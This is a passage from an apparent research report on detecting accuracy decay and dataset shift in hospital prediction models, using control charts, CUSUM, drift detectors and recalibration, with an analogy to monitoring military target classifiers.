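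Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were also unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would answer for harm. The American Medical Association has tried to settle the question for the United States with an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief has no legal force, so a hospital still has to decide who checks each model and who may switch it off. Michigan had already decided this by April 2020, when the committee that oversaw its models could act on the nurses' complaints.

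## Which monitoring methods would have caught the failures

The person responsible for a model can monitor its inputs, its scores, or how well the scores match patient outcomes. Inputs and scores are available as soon as the model runs, but a change in them doesn't prove that accuracy has changed. Comparing scores with outcomes provides better evidence, although treatment distorts the comparison and outcomes arrive late.

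### Checks on inputs

The simplest check counts missing values. The hospital picks a reference period in which the model worked acceptably and measures the share p of patients with no value for a given input. It then raises an alarm when the share in a later batch of n patients falls outside these limits:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends monitoring models with control charts, a standard tool of hospital quality control. In Pennsylvania, 17.7% of cancer visits had no recent laboratory results before the pandemic. On a control chart for a clinic with 1,000 visits a month, the upper limit for this share would be 21.3%. The later share of 24.1% would have raised an alarm in the first full month, without the 180-day wait for outcomes.

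Even if nothing changes, about one batch in 370 falls outside the limits. Mayo's palliative-care model has 126 inputs, so charting each one daily would produce about ten false alarms a month.

A count of missing values can't reveal a fault like the one at Clalit, where a new test kit changed the values themselves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can. For each value x, it compares the share of patients at or below x in the two periods and finds the largest gap:

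D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With 1,000 patients in each period, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, so a large health system can get a significant result from a change too small to matter.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a software library for comparing batches of health data, use a measure of the size of a shift instead:

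JS distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

P and Q are the old and new distributions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The rise in missing results in Pennsylvania gives a distance of only 0.07, although the model lost a large part of its sensitivity at the same time. A hospital therefore has to base its alarm limit on the usual month-to-month variation in its own data.

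The reference period also matters. At Clalit, a chart comparing each week with a fixed period before March 2023 would have shown a growing gap. The shift was gradual, so a chart comparing each week with the week before would have shown little of it.

#### Trials on retinal photographs and chest X-rays

An image has too many pixels to test each one separately for a shift in the data. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three detection methods that avoid this problem, using 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients. They trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease, then simulated shifts by changing which patients or images it received.

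The best method was a second classifier, which works in these steps:

1. Mix images from the reference period with recent ones and split them into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the classifier to tell which period each image came from.
3. Try it on the test set. If it does better than guessing, the two groups of images differ.

This method needs no diagnoses. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, it detected every simulated shift towards lower-quality images and towards patients with other illnesses. But when the recent images came only from women, it needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79% of the time. The other two methods never reliably detected that shift. One compares internal features of the images, and the other applies Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the disease model's outputs.

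Missing that shift would have done little harm, since the disease model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men. The shift towards patients with other illnesses was easy to detect, but it raised sensitivity, which was 58% among patients without such illnesses and 82% among those with them. Specificity was slightly lower among patients with other illnesses, at 96% compared with 98%. Shifts were easier to detect when the images looked more different, which had little to do with how much the errors changed. All three methods gave false alarms about 5% of the time, so a hospital testing once a month would investigate a change that had not happened about every 20 months.

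*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after that shift at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a model that detects 14 findings. A drift detector that combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs flagged both the start and the end of the first wave, each with a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

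When the team simulated other shifts, the detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it missed increases in patients over 65 or inpatients until they reached 30%. The team could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector caught a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it missed every increase they tried. A large radiology service takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one needs months.

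Kore and colleagues take the steady AUROC as evidence that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. It could equally mean that the input change behind the alarm did not harm this model's performance. Both interpretations may be partly right, because an average over 14 findings can hide a loss in one of them, and in their simulations the scores for single findings changed more than the averages. They suggest using an input alarm as a reason to collect labels and re-measure accuracy, which seems the right use.

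#### Alarms without harm

Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether input alarms correspond to lost accuracy. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used two public chest X-ray models that condense each image into 1,024 numbers and compute their predictions from those numbers. Most possible changes to the numbers cancel out in the final calculation, so the researchers could alter them substantially while keeping every prediction the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the condensed images raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor on the models' outputs raised none.

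They then degraded the images in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or lower contrast. The monitor on the condensed images raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the output monitor for 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, but a monitor on the condensed images was best for losses of AUROC. Both models were mediocre even on the original X-rays, and the team had to keep the models although they failed its own quality requirement.

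Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found the same mismatch in data from real hospitals. They tested a tumour-detection model on microscope slide images from two hospitals that used different scanners from the three reference hospitals. On two common measures of shift, images from both hospitals differed from the reference images by about 25 times the normal variation, yet AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. On a third measure, the shift was larger at the hospital where AUROC rose, at about 270 times the normal variation compared with 130 at the other.

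### Checks on outputs

The pathology model's probabilities clustered around 50% at the hospital where it failed. Guan and Zhou used this to build a confidence-based indicator that needs no labels, and it closely tracked the loss of accuracy. But they had only two hospitals to compare, and confidence is a poor measure of accuracy when a model is confidently wrong. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to distinguish photographs of vehicles from those of animals. On their fitted calibration curve, a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponded to a probability of only about 66%.

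Most hospital models give alerts, and the same control chart works for the share of patients who trigger one. The hospital needs only a count of alerts and a count of patients. In the 24 hospitals that recorded the surge of sepsis alerts in 2020, 9.4% of patients had an alert on a typical day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case. Two weeks after the first case, the share was 15.2%, which exceeded the chart's upper limit of 14.6% for the average hospital, with about 286 patients.

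A daily chart at a typical hospital would have raised an alarm during the third week. Michigan turned its alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so the chart would have been only slightly faster than the nurses' complaints. A single chart for all 24 hospitals would have had an alarm limit of 10.3%, which the share exceeded a week earlier. Real charts would need somewhat wider limits because hospitals admit different kinds of patients at weekends.

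The chart is more valuable when alerts disappear, since staff are then unlikely to complain. In Pennsylvania, the share of visits above the alert threshold fell from 35.0% to 28.2%. With 1,000 visits a month, the lower limit would have been 30.5%, so this chart would also have raised an alarm in the first full month.

Checks on a model's outputs can miss major failures. At Michigan, the alert rate of version 1 of Epic's model would have looked normal on a chart whose reference period began at launch. The veterans' risk score always flags the same share of patients, so its alert rate can't change. Counting EuroSCORE's predictions could not have shown that deaths after heart surgery were falling.

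### Checks against outcomes

To check calibration on a rolling basis, a hospital takes the most recent patients whose outcomes it knows, adds up their predicted risks and compares the total with the number of events:

z = (observed events − Σ pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

A z-score beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In one month of 2001, British heart surgery had 98 deaths against a predicted 134, which gives a z-score of about −3.2. A hospital can also refit the calibration line in each period, as Kopanitsa did every month.

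A hospital that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model is fine. Each test also uses only that month's data, so a small error may persist all year without triggering an alarm.

#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small errors instead of judging each batch alone. In its basic form it is

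Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K)

X is the quantity being monitored, such as the average prediction error in each batch, and μ₀ is its normal value. K is an allowance, usually half the smallest change worth detecting. While the model works normally, the allowance keeps C close to zero. After a lasting change, C climbs, and the chart raises an alarm when C passes a limit H.

Franck and colleagues adapt this to calibration. They describe a miscalibrated model with the formula

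g(x) = δxᵞ / (δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ)

where x is the predicted risk and g(x) the actual one. This is the same calibration line as before, with intercept ln δ and slope γ, so a well-calibrated model has δ = γ = 1. The chart then compares two hypotheses, one in which the predictions are right and one in which they are wrong in a particular way. Each patient's outcome moves the total up or down by the logarithm of how much better the second hypothesis fits.

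Suppose a hospital treats a series of patients whose predicted risk of sepsis is 20% and wants to know whether their odds of sepsis have halved, which would make their actual risk 11.1%. It keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. Each patient who stays free of sepsis adds ln(0.889/0.8), or 0.105, and each patient who develops it subtracts 0.588. If the model is right, these changes average -0.033 per patient, so the total stays near zero. If the odds have halved, the total rises by an average of 0.028 per patient.

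With the limit at 4, the chart would raise an alarm after about 110 patients on average if the odds had halved from the start, and give a false alarm about once every 1,900 patients if they hadn't. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports both the delay and the interval between false alarms, since either figure alone can make a monitor look good. The tool applies a CUSUM chart to the gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance, which could reveal a loss of performance confined to one group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* says current maintenance focuses on a single model for the whole population, which can miss such a loss.

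The chart needs predictions and outcomes but no access to the model's workings, so a hospital could use it to monitor a vendor's model. The model must be well calibrated when monitoring starts, or the chart will raise an alarm almost at once.

Franck and colleagues note that statisticians had a similar chart for surgery by 2000. It compares a surgeon's results with a risk model's predictions to track whether the surgeon is getting better or worse, but it can't show whether the surgeon or the model has changed. When deaths fell below the EuroSCORE prediction, British heart units watching such a chart could have correctly concluded that surgery was improving, but the model would still have been out of date.

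#### Trials of calibration detectors

Davis and colleagues, who had earlier studied the kidney models at the Veterans Affairs hospitals, published a different detector in 2020. It keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it slightly after every new patient. It also tracks recent errors in a sliding window, which grows while the errors are stable and shrinks when the newer ones are clearly larger than the older ones. In simulations and case studies, the detector identified calibration drift accurately. After an alarm, it also proposes a stretch of recent data for updating the model, and in the simulations most of that data came from after the drift began. Davis and colleagues designed the detector for many kinds of model, although Franck and colleagues describe it as working only for logistic regression.

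Feng and colleagues simulated a system that forecasts low blood pressure, with one new patient at each time point. They changed the relation between inputs and outcome after the 30th patient, and a CUSUM chart of the errors raised an alarm at the 35th. That is very fast, but the change was large and the outcome was known within 15 minutes. For outcomes that take longer, they suggest tracking an earlier one. A hospital with a model of 30-day survival could measure how well it predicts survival to day 5, and investigate if those predictions get worse. The earlier outcome doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

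#### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60% at launch, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 190

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Michigan had 2,552 cases in about 10.5 months, or 243 a month, so it would have collected enough cases in less than a month. A hospital with ten cases a month would need 19 months.

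These figures assume that the hospital knows the original 60% exactly. If it also has to estimate the 60% from its own patients, it needs about 390 cases in each period, or more than three years of data per period at the smaller hospital. To find the cases the model missed, it also has to check patients who had no alert. At Michigan's sepsis rate, finding 190 cases requires determining whether about 2,900 patients had sepsis.

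Larger failures take much less data to detect. About 25 cases are enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 33%, Michigan's result for version 1, from an expected 60%. Collecting them would take three days at Michigan and two and a half months at the smaller hospital. Detecting the Pennsylvania model's fall from 58.8% to 42.3% would require data on about 70 deaths. The confidence interval for the 42.3% figure implies roughly 310 deaths in seven months, so 70 would have taken about seven weeks, plus the 180-day label delay.

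### Monitoring that triggers an update

Some systems correct the model automatically when a check fails. Levy, Coppa and colleagues tested this in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) on 34,912 patients with COVID-19 at 12 Northwell Health hospitals in New York, from March 2020 to May 2022. They trained three models on 7,346 of the patients to predict 28-day survival, then ran them on 25,677 later patients.

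After every 500 new patients, the system calculated the average gap between predicted and observed survival for the latest 2,000. If the gap exceeded 0.03, it updated the model. The results for the team's main model over the whole later period were as follows.

| Update | AUROC | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.758 | 0.119 |
| Intercept only | 0.753 | 0.021 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.755 | 0.016 |
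| All weights refitted | 0.749 | 0.014 |

The simplest update removed most of the error, probably because the model without updates was mainly predicting too many deaths for patients in general. About 23% of the earlier patients died, compared with 11% of the later ones, and this 12-point difference almost exactly matches that model's error.

The trial is better evidence that the repair worked than of how quickly the system detects drift. The gap was already 0.047 when the team first tested the model at a hospital outside its training data, so an update was due almost at once. The team also tuned the window and the threshold, and another hospital might need different settings. With 2,000 patients per window, a small hospital could wait years for the first check.

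Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. In one simulated scenario in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, the event rate stayed constant, and every updating method left the model less well calibrated than no updating did. When the event rate rose or fell, the intercept drifted further from zero at each check if the model was not updated, but stayed close to zero if it was.

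*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration performed better than other strategies, and that its performance depended least on how much past data each update used. This fits Levy's results, since recalibration estimates only one or two numbers and so adds much less noise than refitting dozens of weights on a few hundred events. A hospital with enough events can probably recalibrate on a schedule and refit only when a check shows that the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk.

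A model that changes after every patient is harder to check, because no version lasts long enough for researchers to collect a test set. Jenkins and colleagues propose predicting each patient's outcome, then recording the error once the outcome is known and before using it to update the model. The running record of errors measures the accuracy of the updating system as a whole.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

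Several methods from 2026 try to estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains why this is impossible without assumptions. If there is no limit on how the new data can differ from the old, the same inputs are compatible with any level of accuracy. Analysts therefore have to assume what has stayed the same.

The most common assumption is that only the mix of patients has changed. An analyst can then reweight old patients with known outcomes to resemble the current ones:

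estimated accuracy = Σ(wᵢ × correctᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here correctᵢ is 1 if the model was right about old patient i and 0 if it was wrong, and the weight wᵢ is how many times as common such patients are now as they were then. If a model is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and the share of older patients grows from 20% to 50%, the estimated accuracy drops from 86% to 80%.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how this goes wrong, using the example of a music service whose model predicts which customers will leave. The inputs can look the same whether customers become less active or a software fault records active customers as inactive. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which assumes that the recorded inputs have changed while the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in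 the estimated F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV.

| What changed | Assume no loss | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the kind of change it assumed. When both kinds of change occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues recommend measuring faults in the data pipeline separately and reproducing them in old labelled data, which generally improved the estimates.

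The reweighting method would probably have gone wrong in the same way with the Pennsylvania cancer model. To match the higher share of missing laboratory results in 2020, it would have given more weight to earlier patients without results, who were mostly healthy.

Hospitals also know some outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for changes in patient mix at the same time. On a database of intensive-care records, their estimates of a model's error were closer to the true value than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The correction assumes that doctors decided whom to test based only on information in the records. That assumption fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and the records don't mention it.

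If the hospital can review at least some charts, it can avoid relying entirely on such assumptions. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. For an event rate, the basic idea is

estimate = average automatic label for all patients + average of (reviewed label − automatic label) in the reviewed sample

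Suppose billing codes show sepsis in 5% of all patients. In a random sample of 500 charts, nurses find it in 7% of patients and the codes in 4.5%. The method adds this 2.5-point difference to the 5%, giving an estimate of 7.5%. The sample corrects the codes' bias, and if the codes mostly agree with the nurses, the estimate is more precise than one from the 500 charts alone. The paper extends the method to sensitivity, false-positive rates and AUROC. Its tests used simulated data and wine ratings, so the method's value in a hospital is still unproven.

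### Matching methods to failures

"Demonstrated" in the table below means someone ran the method, or a close equivalent, and it revealed the problem. "Inferred" means the published figures suggest the method would have revealed it.

| Failure | Method | Earliest likely alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | Silent running before launch, with local outcomes | Within a month | Inferred |
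| Surge of sepsis alerts, 2020 | Alert-rate chart | Third week after the first case | Inferred |
| Cancer deaths, Pennsylvania | Charts of missing results and of visits flagged | First full month | Inferred |
| US veterans' risk score | PPV and event rate, checked after 90 days | Spring 2020 | Inferred |
| Software change, Boston | Missing-value chart | First days | Inferred |
| New laboratory kit, Clalit | Input test against a fixed period | Within a few months | Demonstrated in live use |
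| New troponin code, Mayo | Count of tests | Unknown | Demonstrated in live use |
| EuroSCORE, British heart surgery | Rolling calibration or CUSUM | One month nationally, about two years in one unit | Inferred |
| Kopanitsa's four systems | Monthly calibration | First months after launch | Demonstrated in live use, with no repair |
| COVID-19 survival, Northwell | Rolling calibration with updates | First check | Demonstrated in a replay |

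Comparing the Epic model's local accuracy at Michigan with the figures Epic had reported, or with a minimum set by the hospital, would have caught the validation gap, whereas monitoring for change would not. The benefit of this comparison is inferred, because nobody ran version 1 silently at Michigan before launch. Mass General Brigham and Tufts later ran version 2 silently, which shows that hospitals can do this with a vendor's model.

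The inferred matches benefit from hindsight, because a chart of missing laboratory results is easy to choose after learning that missing results were part of the problem. A hospital in early 2020 would have had to watch many inputs at once, and in April most of them would have raised alarms. Someone would then have had to work out which alarms mattered when the hospital had few people to spare. A fair trial would run the whole set of charts on a live model for several years and count both the useful and the useless alarms. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or a single private dataset. The trials since then have also replayed old records or simulated the shifts.

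## What the clinical record suggests for military classifiers

A military classifier is software that labels sensor data, for example by marking vehicles in drone imagery or identifying an object on a warning display as a missile. There is much less public evidence about the accuracy of these systems than about that of hospital models, so this section argues by analogy from the hospital findings. None of the clinical studies tested a military system, and the amount of accuracy a sepsis model loses can't predict how much a tank detector will lose. The comparison can only suggest how accuracy falls and why nobody notices.

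The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe defense systems as more complex, more consequential and more heavily regulated than commercial AI, such as self-driving cars and chatbots. Hospital models are arguably closer to defense systems than chatbots are, because their errors can kill people, but much of the software hospitals use goes through no outside review.

Most of the hospital models forecast an event, whereas a military classifier labels something that already exists, which makes it more like a diagnostic test. If tanks become rarer but look the same, van Amsterdam's results imply that sensitivity and specificity should hold while PPV falls. Suppose 10 in every million images show a missile launcher, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags 9 of the 10 launchers and about 1,000 other images, so its PPV is 0.9%. Version 1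 of Epic's sepsis model had far worse sensitivity and specificity at Michigan, but its PPV was 12% because sepsis is much more common.

### Accuracy lost outside test conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the testers first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then switched to a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program had done well under ideal conditions, but after the switch it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90% accuracy.

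The 90% in the headline is therefore a confidence score, not a measured accuracy. Scores of 90% imply nine correct answers for each error, but the program made three errors for each correct answer, so it overstated its odds of being right by a factor of 27. Mount Sinai's malnutrition model overstated the odds of malnutrition about threefold for patients with a predicted risk of 50%.

This is a validation gap, because accuracy fell when the testers changed the data, not after a period in service. They changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

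Ten labelled images from the second sensor would almost certainly have been enough to reveal an error this large. A program that is right 90% of the time would get five or fewer of the ten right in about one test in 600, while a program that is right 25% of the time would do so in 98% of tests.

The evidence on snow is weaker. Sputnik's *Project Maven* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg report on Maven, a US military system that, among other things, uses computer vision to find equipment in imagery. According to the quotation, people correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% on a snowy day. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making the system look bad, so it is poor support for the exact figures. AIChief describes a similar problem in Ukraine, where algorithms trained on desert imagery from the Middle East and Afghanistan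 struggled to recognize tanks in snow. The US military then collected new satellite images of Russian equipment and retrained the algorithms, which significantly improved their accuracy.

Moving a desert-trained model to Ukraine exposes a validation gap, much like moving a sepsis model to a hospital with different patients. If a model already working in Ukraine does worse whenever it snows, the loss is temporary, like that of Mount Sinai's no-show model in bad weather. Neither case is evidence of lasting decay. The quoted figures also omit false alarms and human scores for snowy days, so they don't show how much snow widened the difference between people and software.

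Each new region could open another gap. The Wire China interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, about how the technology moved from deserts to the South China Sea. By September 2026, all US combatant commands were using Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Some fatal errors involved classification but show no sign of performance decay. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry found a combination of causes, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the autonomous operation of the batteries. The listed causes concern the system's design and use,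 and do not include a loss of accuracy over time.

In March 2026 an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, according to Lawfare. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike to failings in target databases, including a missed note that the site was a school. If that account is right, the fault was in the inputs, and better image recognition might not have prevented the strike. Lawfare lists it alongside mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. A mistaken strike alone is not evidence that a classifier failed, let alone that its accuracy had fallen since deployment.

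Newer tests don't show whether military classifiers perform worse over time in service. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes trials of AI tools that help with targeting. Such trials can reveal errors, but the tools have no earlier record in service to compare the results with. To establish decay, testers would need at least two measurements of the same fielded classifier under comparable conditions, and none of the cases above provides them.

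### How the conditions differ

| Condition | Hospital model | Military classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How often true outcomes become known | For most patients, within days or months | Often only for objects that someone later inspects |
| How common the target is | Sepsis affects roughly 1% to 12% of patients | Ranges from many vehicles a day in a large war to no nuclear missile attack in history |
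| Who controls the inputs | Clinicians, laboratories and software teams | The military controls its own sensors, but not the weather or the target's appearance |
| Whether an adversary adapts | No | Yes, with camouflage, decoys or false data |
| What acting on an output does to the evidence | Treatment can prevent the event | A strike can destroy the object |
| Whether outsiders may test the system | Sometimes, if a hospital shares its data | Seldom, because systems and results are often secret |

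The missing outcomes in military records are unlikely to be a random sample. Analysts have more reason to recheck objects the software flagged than images in which it found nothing. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area, the classifier finds 60, and analysts later discover 10 of the 40 it missed. The records now show 70 tanks, so the classifier's measured sensitivity is 60 out of 70, or 86%, while its true sensitivity is 60%.

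Snow then reduces true sensitivity to 30%. If analysts again discover a quarter of the missed tanks, or about 18 of 70, measured sensitivity is 30/48, or about 63%, which is still higher than the true sensitivity before the snow. A chart would show that detections had halved, but they would also have halved if half the tanks had left.

A strike can also hide a false alarm. Suppose the software labels a tractor as a missile launcher and a crew destroys it. If the wreck is hard to identify, an analyst may record a successful strike on a launcher, and the false alarm then counts as correct. In hospitals, by contrast, successful treatment makes correct alerts look false. The Patriot's error was hard to miss because the crew it killed belonged to an ally, which held an inquiry.

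An adversary makes dataset shift both more likely and harder to detect. An enemy who knew how a classifier worked would look for a barely visible change that caused many errors, the kind that the monitors tested on retinal photographs were most likely to miss. The enemy could also adapt again after each repair, so a good result from last year's test may no longer apply.

This gives armed forces a better reason for secrecy than a software vendor has, but secrecy also prevents published, independent checks like the Michigan study of Epic's model. The Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of particular autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

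### How long an accuracy check would take

An army that confirms ten targets a year would need 19 years to collect the 190 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. If it also had to estimate the original 60% from confirmed targets, it would need about 39 years of cases from before the fall and another 39 from after it.

Larger drops in performance would show up sooner. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, as in the quoted figures for Maven, would take about 20 confirmed tanks, or two years at the same rate. But a snowy spell would end long before then, so the military would need to group results by weather instead of waiting for the overall average to change.

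Ten targets a year is also far too low a rate for a large war. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. An army fighting at that scale could probably confirm 190 targets within days if it kept the video and had people to review it. The 19-year estimate applies to rare targets and to systems that are little used in peacetime.

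When targets are rare, finding the ones the classifier missed may be harder than waiting for them to occur. At 10 launchers per million images, a random sample would need about 19 million images to contain 190 launchers. Reviewing them at five seconds each would take more than 26,000 hours. Hospitals have the same problem on a much smaller scale, because the events they look for are far more common.

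#### Nuclear warning

No warning system has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody can calculate such a system's sensitivity from experience. Operators can count false alarms and investigate each one, so they would see a rise in them during ordinary operation. They might not notice if a classifier lost the ability to recognize an attack, because on a day without one it could show the same empty display as a working classifier.

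Staged tests and other countries' missile launches give the operators some known objects to detect, but the numbers are small. If a system detects all n objects in a series of independent tests, the lower 95% confidence limit for its sensitivity is

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier detects the attack in all of twenty tests, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its sensitivity is 86%. Showing with the same confidence that sensitivity is at least 99% would take 299 tests without a miss. The result would still apply only to attacks that resemble the tests, and an attacker would have strong reason to use a different kind.

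Several methods that worked in hospitals lose most of their value here. Recalibration and cumulative-sum charts of calibration both need a supply of real events. A team could lower the estimated probability of an attack after a series of false alarms, but without attacks it couldn't tell whether the new estimates were right. Lowering the estimates might also make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

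### The case against the analogy

Armed forces can stage test cases whose correct labels they already know. An army can park a tank in a field and photograph it from several angles, but a hospital can't give patients sepsis to test an alert. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, reports, for example, that a missile-defense system on Guam detected, tracked and intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile target. With a dedicated range, a team could collect 190 test cases in weeks instead of waiting 19 years.

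That answers much of the objection about sample size, although 190 photographs of the same three tanks contain far less information than photographs of 190 tanks in different places. The targets must also look like the enemy's. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, which is why researchers increasingly train algorithms on artificial images. If they also test on artificial images, the training and test images may contain the same mistakes. DOT&E has also reported gaps in open-air test ranges for long-range attacks that depend on networks of sensors and weapons.

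The Air Force result partly supports this objection, because the testers found the failure while the program was still experimental. In Houston, staff were already using Epic's model during the period the published test covered.

Control over sensors and software is another difference. Many of the clinical failures began with an uncoordinated change, such as Boston's new item numbers, Clalit's laboratory kit or Mayo's troponin code. A military that owns its sensors and approves every software change should have fewer uncoordinated changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

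But strict configuration control doesn't prevent decay. Kopanitsa's four hospital systems all became less well calibrated although nobody had changed them. An enemy can also adapt to a frozen classifier, and a slow approval process could delay the kind of retraining that helped Maven in the snow.

People can also check a classifier's output more easily than a forecast. An analyst can look at an image and see whether it shows a tank, but a nurse can't see whether a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess AI when it is restricted to narrow uses, because they still have a good idea of what the results should look like.

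This safeguard works better for false alarms than for missed targets, since an analyst who sees only flagged images can't catch targets in the others. It also takes time. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war with Iran, and that human oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded. A blurred radar return on a warning display may also give an operator much less to judge by than a clear photograph of a tank.

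### The lessons that carry over

The case for testing models where they will be used is at least as strong for military classifiers as for hospital models. An overall accuracy figure from a desert range can't show how well a classifier will work with another sensor, angle or season. Before relying on a classifier in a new region, a unit could run it on live imagery without acting on its output, have analysts label a sample of the images without seeing that output, and compare the results. If the sample included images in which the classifier found nothing, the unit could also estimate how many targets it misses. For rare targets, the unit would have to add staged ones.

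Developers' figures deserve the same caution as Epic's. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The Air Force test showed that a classifier's confidence is not a reliable guide either. A commander needs figures for both missed targets and false alarms under the expected conditions, since a single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of either.

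Logging inputs may be even more useful to the military than to hospitals, because the truth about a target can emerge years later. If a unit has saved the image, the sensor settings, the weather, the software version and the classifier's output, investigators can check the original label when new evidence appears. They can also run later versions of the classifier on the same image. With ten confirmed targets a year, a five-year archive would contain 50 real cases for testing each update, provided developers kept them out of the training data. The older cases might no longer resemble current equipment.

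Charts of inputs and outputs can also show when a military classifier needs investigating. A sudden change in image quality or in the share of images flagged can trigger a check even without confirmed targets. But such changes are harder to interpret than in a hospital, where a surge of alerts at least prompts someone to examine the patients. In a war, the enemy may have moved, hidden or learned to deceive the classifier, and any of these could produce the same fall in detections.

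### What US policy requires after fielding

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the part of the department that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way forces use the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

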